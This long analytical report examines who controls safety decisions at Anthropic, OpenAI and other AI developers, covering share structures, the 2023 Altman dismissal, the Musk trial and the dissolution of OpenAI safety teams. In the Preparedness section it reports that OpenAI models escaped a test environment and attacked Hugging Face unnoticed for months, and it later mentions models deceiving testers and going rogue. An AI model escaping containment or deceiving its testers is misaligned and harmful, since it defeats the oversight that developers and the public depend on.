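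In the filing, Anthropic justifies the extra votes by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, but objects that a small group's judgments about safety and acceptable uses may shape Anthropic's models for years. The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth lend the company's claim some support, but the pledges don't show that the seven will judge a particular danger correctly or keep caring about safety as much as they do now.

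### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four directors. According to Popular AI, the company's registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Even if the trust can block decisions in special cases, a trustee who wants to delay an ordinary product launch will probably have to persuade directors or replace them.

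The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

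These trustees have experience with large institutions and weighing expert advice, but they may struggle to judge a dispute over how to test a model unless safety researchers can brief them directly.

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees now serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the founders can't remove an inconvenient trustee by refusing to renew the appointment, although the other trustees can.

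The trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board on 7 October, before the registration statement appeared. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust had the right to choose a majority, but because the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, its three directors needed support from at least one of the others to win a vote.

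Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust's power to elect directors is supposed to keep them independent of management, but it also lets a senior executive help oversee nominations.

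### The employees' vote and the end of the trust

Public accounts differ on how much power the employees' Class E shares carry. The registration statement's cover limits them to "certain limited matters", and Popular AI refers to "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to let employees cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

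These accounts are consistent if Class E shares let employees vote mainly on changes to how the company is controlled, including whether the founders may override the trustees. Nothing in these accounts suggests that employees can vote on a budget, a dismissal or the release of a model. Safety researchers hold Class E shares as employees, not as a separate group, so colleagues who build and sell products could outvote them.

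The vote could still protect safety research. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust, they would have to convince employees, including many who joined Anthropic because of its stated mission. But the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift gives a reason to doubt that employees would resist, since those with large holdings of ordinary stock have a lot to gain from rapid growth. Class E shares carry no profits, but employees who also own Class A shares still have a financial interest.

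Before the listing, outsiders knew little about how anyone could end the trust. According to loops, the charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trustees and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. Anthropic had not published the separate trust agreement, which loops presumed contained another way to end the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that highlighted one such way, termination by a supermajority of investors. The paper still concluded that Anthropic's model was better than OpenAI's.

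The new structure appears to have moved at least part of this power from investors to founders and employees. This would protect the trust from shareholders who want faster returns, but it would also make the trust less independent of the founders, whose decisions it may have to check. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's share will disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, which would leave them to balance profit against the mission without trustees who could replace them for getting the balance wrong.

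### OpenAI after October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company. Ordinarily, the other shareholders could outvote it, but under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's trust chooses four of that company's seven directors.

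The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Under the agreement, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Without that power, the committee could only enforce rules written by executives and could not act on dangers those rules missed.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the nonprofit's mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the Foundation mainly handing out grants. But she worries that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In terms of the earlier calculation, the two boards are protectors that share much of their risk. A director who approved a launch on one board may later have to judge it on the other.

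Not all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, sits only on the Foundation's board. He is a computer scientist who has worked on mathematical proofs that small changes to an input cannot mislead a neural network. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Both can understand a technical objection, and neither owes his seat to the company. But the Foundation's other directors can outvote them on anything that goes to its full board, including the removal of company directors.

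Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or a designee then ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This authority comes with the job, so it would pass to Altman's successor whether or not that person was a founder.

An agreement with a public official is harder to drop than a board resolution, because OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone. But the agreement depends on the official being willing to enforce it. One legal critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general for changes if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. The critic expected Altman to be persuasive. Investors could then put pressure on the safety arrangements by offering less for the shares, even without a vote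 on those arrangements.

### Meta, SpaceX and younger companies

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, holds about 60% of its votes. No outside trust or foundation appoints any of Meta's directors, so his votes can decide the election of every director. He could replace a board that halted a release against his wishes, and other shareholders could do little against a safety team that he supported.

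SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, also has shares with unequal votes. Deccan Chronicle reports that they give its founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, significant voting power. Musk therefore runs the company day to day and has a large say in who supervises him. Anthropic's founders collectively hold a majority of the general vote, but they cannot choose most of the board.

Private companies do not have to publish a prospectus, so there is less evidence about them. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer. Press reports in 2025 said that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. This unusual arrangement would let her outvote directors who opposed her, whereas Zuckerberg would have to replace directors who opposed him. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI,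 has not disclosed its founders' voting terms.

### A disputed release

Suppose a safety team finds that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The chief executive thinks the tests exaggerate the danger and wants to release the model in a week.

Stokel-Walker points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. A safety team that disagreed with management about a release would most naturally approach Narasimhan and Liddell, who made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed. The trust put both of them on the board, so the chief executive cannot remove them. They could bring the dispute to the whole board, which has the general power to overrule management.

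The result could depend on a single board seat if the three directors from outside the trust's group support the chief executive and the tie-breaking rule from before the listing still applies.

| The trust's directors | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in office, all for delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Four in office, one for release | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Three in office, all for delay | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie and releases |

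If the board supports the release, the trustees can replace the directors they chose, and the new majority can delay the model, though finding new directors within a week would be difficult. Public shareholders can't force a delay, because the founders' 50.1% of the vote would defeat any shareholder proposal.

A majority of Anthropic's board can also dismiss the chief executive. Dario Amodei would keep his seat as a director unless the founders voted him out, because the trust doesn't fill that seat. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders could then ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to resign, with no formal vote on who should run the company. At Anthropic, a similar revolt might have legal force. If employees refused to join, the trust's directors would be in a much stronger position than OpenAI's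 were.

At OpenAI, the team would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which would make a recommendation to Altman. If Altman rejected it, the SSC could halt the release on its own. This is a more direct way to stop a model than Anthropic's, because it does not require a majority of the company's board. But the committee would need to learn of the disagreement before the launch and hear the objection in the researchers' own terms. If a summary described the matter as settled, the committee might see no reason to intervene.

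OpenAI's company directors could dismiss Altman, and the Foundation could replace those directors if they refused. But many people sit on both boards, so the directors who refused might make up much of the board deciding whether to remove them. Kolter could lead a committee that stopped the model, but he could not dismiss Altman by himself.

Neither company's safety team has any of these powers. Its members can make their case to people who have the right to act, but they have no seat or vote on the bodies that decide on the release. They also work for the chief executive whose decision they are challenging. Their best protection in this dispute would be a reliable way to reach Narasimhan and Liddell, or Kolter, without a manager's permission.

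### Whether anyone would use these powers

Frazier described the choice of Anthropic's trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same is true of OpenAI's committee. The documents give both bodies the right to resist a chief executive, but halting a valuable product would take confidence in the evidence and a willingness to take the blame for lost revenue. Aprill adds that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company governs itself, because companies have to publish so little.

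Anthropic's filing offers some clues about what its leaders would do under pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It will accept evaluators embedded in the company, but will take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the rest of the industry does too. It also warns investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. An executive who wanted to overrule a safety team could cite that warning to the board.

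A prospectus is poor evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety. The company's lawyers have reason to warn investors about every commercial danger and to avoid promises that might later support a lawsuit. Whether the company accepts embedded evaluators is better evidence, because people checking claims about a model can't find anything wrong without access.

Control can also change quickly. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and added new share classes for founders and employees when it listed two months later. Stokel-Walker reports that further changes would need substantial agreement from several parties. That requirement makes a sudden change less likely, but the founders and employees may be among the parties whose agreement matters most.

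The best-known case of an AI company's board dismissing its chief executive is weak evidence of how directors would handle a dangerous model. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. An independent review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

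## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2026, several of the people who had removed Altman testified about their reasons. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, had sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of turning a charity into a business that enriched its insiders. The trial, *Musk v. OpenAI*, produced the best evidence yet about who controlled the company in 2023. The evidence about what happened to its safety teams afterwards is weaker and comes mostly from company statements, people who resigned, and press reports that cite anonymous sources.

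OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the case. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as The Gleaner (2026) reported, and safety came up mainly where it bore on Altman's honesty or the nonprofit's duties. Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

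The founders had fallen out over control of OpenAI years earlier, when Altman and Musk both wanted to run it. Altman testified that the founders did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, "could be under the control of any one person". He recalled that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company after he died, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, said Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but Musk did leave without getting control.

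### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI's business. Most of its directors had no financial stake in that business, and their main duty was to ensure that OpenAI built AGI safely. They could also dismiss Altman, the chief executive, "at least in theory" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). Altman didn't have a majority of voting shares that he could use to replace them, and he still doesn't. California Insider puts Microsoft's stake after the 2025 restructuring at 27%, slightly more than the nonprofit's, but the nonprofit still appoints every director.

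Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had gathered evidence for his fellow directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. The evidence filled a 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Helen Toner, another director, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Altman rejected these accounts and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

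This testimony fits the later review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The reviewers produced no written report, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by the newsletter Tech Brew, so outsiders can't check how they reached that finding. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here, because directors can't judge whether to stop a release if they can't believe the chief executive's account of a safety test. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted for the dismissal, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

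The most specific safety allegation at the trial came from Musk's lawyer, who contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the lawyer's version of the facts, and the jury never ruled on it. In the press accounts of their testimony, neither Toner nor Sutskever described Altman's dismissal as an attempt to stop a particular model.

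The dismissal lasted five days. Fortune (2025) recounts that employees and investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, which made the staff's threat to resign believable because they could leave together and had somewhere to go. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup", though she knew this only from reports. The remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put the rival company's leaders in charge. Sutskever eventually signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement, and he testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

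Many employees also held shares. The trial revealed that two founders, Brockman and Sutskever, now hold stakes worth about $30 billion and $7 billion, though these were worth far less in 2023. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite his stake, so money did not determine everyone's position. His later change of mind is consistent with wanting to protect either his shares or the research he had helped to build, because he would have lost both if the company had collapsed.

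Altman regained his job because the people who built OpenAI's models were ready to follow him and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Employee loyalty and investor pressure reinforced each other, and it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone. Altman returned under a largely new board, so he had founder control in practice, but it depended on employees and Microsoft, who could have backed someone else. A founder with a majority of the votes, like Zuckerberg, could have replaced the directors without their help.

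Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI partly filled this gap in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter to the board. He now chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, were to lead research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher and then run it at a very large scale. The plan would need a lot of computing power.

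In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already obtained to the problem of making superintelligent AI behave as intended.

OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had "secured to date", which fixed the baseline at July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. It also promised the computing power to a research problem rather than to a specific team. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, and it could have counted their work toward the promise too.

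The schedule was unclear too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear rules for calculating the 20%. The interpretations this person described would have produced very different amounts of computing power.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
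| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. A share that small in the first year would break the promise under the first two interpretations but not the third. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, long before anyone could check in the fourth year whether it had kept the promise under the third interpretation.

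About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less than 20% in OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets. Researchers could request "flex" capacity for new projects between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing capacity held back its more ambitious ideas.

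All these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. In its exit agreements, OpenAI then threatened to take shares from departing employees who criticised it. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Executives probably did refuse the requests, since the sources agree with one another, but people close to one team may not know what other teams asked for or why executives gave those teams priority.

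Five of the sources said that getting computing power became harder after the November crisis, while another said it had been a problem from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. The sources said that without him, the team had nobody with enough political standing to win arguments over its allocation of computing power.

Both defenders and critics of founder control can find support in this. Sutskever was a founder, the chief scientist and a director, and by most accounts the team did worse once he was gone. Defenders can argue that he never had control and that a founder with secure votes would have lasted longer. But if the dissenting source is right, Sutskever could not get the team what OpenAI had promised even when he was most influential.

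Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI described this as a reorganisation. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research division so that they would not be isolated. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing models already in development much more than theoretical methods for controlling future ones.

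This was a real disagreement about research. Altman later told the *New Yorker*, according to Tech Brew's summary, that he did not feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run safety projects. People who share his preference for testing could reasonably have moved processors away from Superalignment. But less than a year earlier, OpenAI had called the problem the team was working on critical to its mission, and the executives' public reply to Leike gave no technical reason to think the team's approach had failed.

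Salib argues that the resignations are evidence that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously. If Superalignment had merely become obsolete, researchers as talented as Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. Instead they left what was arguably the best place in the world to study advanced AI. This makes obsolescence less plausible, but Salib underestimates their other options. Sutskever started his own company, and John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. People can leave because they expect to do better research elsewhere, even if their old employer still takes the problem seriously.

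OpenAI was launching products quickly, and competition for processors within the company best explains why it refused the Superalignment team's requests. It had demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, days before the team's leaders left. The change in research priorities may explain why executives felt comfortable denying the team processors. There is no mention in the available accounts of an investor telling them to do so, although investors had reason to welcome more products.

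### How many people left

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up".

The estimate rests on Kokotajlo's knowledge of his former colleagues, since OpenAI published no staff list to confirm it. The available names make it plausible. Goldman names ten researchers who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had also worked on governance, makes 12 of the 14 departures that Kokotajlo's figures imply, if he counted all 12 among the original 30. But the estimate doesn't show how many safety researchers OpenAI hired in the meantime. Kokotajlo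 also acknowledged that some former Superalignment members were doing similar work on other teams.

He could not speak for everyone's reasons, but his own concerns about OpenAI's culture had begun before the board crisis. He thought the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal". It seemed to him that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, though he said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, safety researchers had lost some freedom to publish as well as computing power.

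OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that it welcomed rigorous debate about risks. The company had said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so a belief that AGI was far off is a poor explanation for why it let its AGI safety staff shrink. Some leading researchers did hold that belief at the time, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought that AGI was decades away and that people worried too much about it. An executive who agreed with them might reasonably have let the safety staff shrink.

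### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that in October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as head of the AGI Readiness team and OpenAI disbanded it. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that it studied the risks of AGI and worried especially about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left.

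She also told the jury that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research while she worked there. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without work like her team's. According to the Mendocino Voice, she said Superalignment ended in late 2024 as well, but reports from May 2024 show that the team had already closed. Her account of her own job is more reliable than this date, although she was a witness for Musk.

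OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of computing power, which deals with Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike's complaint supports the lawyers, because the Superalignment team could not do its most ambitious research without more processors. Commercial deals can pay for safety research that a poorer nonprofit could not afford. But the team's experience suggests that safety researchers may get little of the computing power those deals provide.

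The closure of AGI Readiness is harder to explain than that of Superalignment, because a team studying policy and the concentration of power would not have competed heavily for processors. Campbell's testimony points to commercial priorities, and her team's subject was awkward for a company trying to become one of the few with the most capable AI. But she was one witness, and OpenAI may have judged that other teams could do this work.

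Altman announced a Mission Alignment team in September 2024, led by Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The columnist disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that it had reassigned the members. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

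The effect on safety research depends on what the seven people did. Platformer described their job as promoting OpenAI's mission, while Ropek cited the company's description of it as work to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The reorganisation took little away from technical safety research if they mainly explained the mission to colleagues and the public. If they also tested or designed safeguards, the effect depends on whether they could continue that work in their new jobs. There is too little evidence to blame Altman, investors or a rival.

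Achiam was later one of several witnesses at the trial who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*. He testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to safety. By August, Achiam had also left OpenAI.

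On the day the news about Mission Alignment appeared, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not affect the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that the company would drop those promises because it was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Her objection fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory because managers can measure ad revenue much more easily than users' trust.

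Some of OpenAI's safety work grew while these teams closed. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. That is a large sum for the field, though at its August 2026 sales rate OpenAI would take in that much in under two hours. Researchers outside the company can study ideas that its managers might reject. But OpenAI points out that outside researchers often lack the advanced models and computing power that some alignment research needs, so the grant could not replace a strong internal team.

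### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and tools. The attack went on for months before anyone noticed.

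OpenAI denied the report, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it, and apologises for Engadget's earlier account. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

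The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) helps narrow the disagreement. Both sides accept that different senior people are responsible for different kinds of risk, but they disagree about whether those people still form one team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on AI systems that could improve themselves. But the change followed the departure of Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, in July, when OpenAI moved safety back into its research division.

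Dividing the work could improve it, because the engineers who build the models may not act on a central team's warnings, and experts who work beside those engineers may find problems sooner. But each specialist may see only part of a danger. For example, a model might be moderately good at both hacking and deceiving its testers, and neither result would look alarming by itself. Whether OpenAI has avoided this problem depends on how much time and authority Jain has to combine the findings, and on whether she can take an objection to Altman or the SSC.

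Investor pressure is a plausible cause of the reorganisation. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and described the change as streamlining. Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company had closed its video app, Sora. A business that wants to look efficient to future shareholders may merge or divide teams even if no investor has asked it to. But there is no direct evidence that Altman regarded Preparedness as a side quest, and the argument for moving experts closer to engineers does not depend on a share sale.

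OpenAI's later decisions suggest that safety testing still had influence. In early August the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that at about the start of October OpenAI shelved the launch of a model in its Astra series that had failed its safety tests. Changing a launch because of a test result is much better evidence of the tests' influence than an organisation chart. However, the decisions came soon after a public embarrassment, when executives had unusually strong reasons to be careful, and OpenAI did not say who made the August decision.

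### Christiano joins and Robinson resigns

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, giving OpenAI's safety researchers a potential ally with formal authority. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put his subjective estimate of the risk from a loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

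The Foundation appointed Christiano, who said this publicly on the day he joined, which is some evidence that its board wants to hear objections. He also wrote that his fellow committee members and the company's leaders were taking the issues seriously. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an informed committee member has less need to approve whatever the chief executive recommends. But Christiano said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

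Less than a month later, David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He argued that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but that its mistakes would become more dangerous as its models grew more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use layers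 of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the failures that Robinson described, but they would not necessarily slow the succession of launches, his main complaint. OpenAI did show that it was willing to delay at least one launch when it shelved Astra's.

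Robinson's account points to competition more than to a single founder's wishes. Altman can postpone a launch, but a company that does so alone may lose customers, employees and funding to its rivals. Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman had backed the plan. Both may have meant it, but supporting a joint slowdown does not commit a chief executive to slowing down alone. Robinson's former colleagues could therefore run out of time to finish their tests even with Altman's support.

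## Safety research at other founder-led AI companies

Anthropic is the best test of whether committed founders can protect safety research from competition. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021 and have always presented it as the more careful developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic planned to publish its safety methods and become known for responsible practices, so that rivals would copy those practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

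This plan gives safety researchers some standing, because their work attracts people the company wants to hire. But it works best if Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A founder who believes in the plan therefore has a safety argument for keeping up with rivals, and could use it against a safety team that asks for a delay.

### Anthropic's safety teams

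Anthropic hired some of the researchers who left OpenAI. Jan Leike joined in the same month he resigned from OpenAI, while John Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's safety research has kept pace with the rest of the company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, but the policy they examined has no such minimum. Anthropic has therefore avoided OpenAI's mistake of promising safety research a share of its computing power and not delivering it, but its researchers have no published figure to hold it to.

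Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. One was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The system's performance against the safeguards on chemical and biological weapons had to match that of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself. The work also makes Claude, its AI model, safer to sell, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that a commercial company would support this kind of safety research.

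Safety researchers have also gained better ways to raise objections. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and let employees inquire informally about possible breaches. Since April Anthropic has had to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, according to its log of policy changes. The briefings help more if safety researchers give some of them.

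*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety staff resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not describe a particular decision, so his letter is weak evidence that the team's influence changed.

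### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, but they later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

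In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk". Amodei refused to back down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

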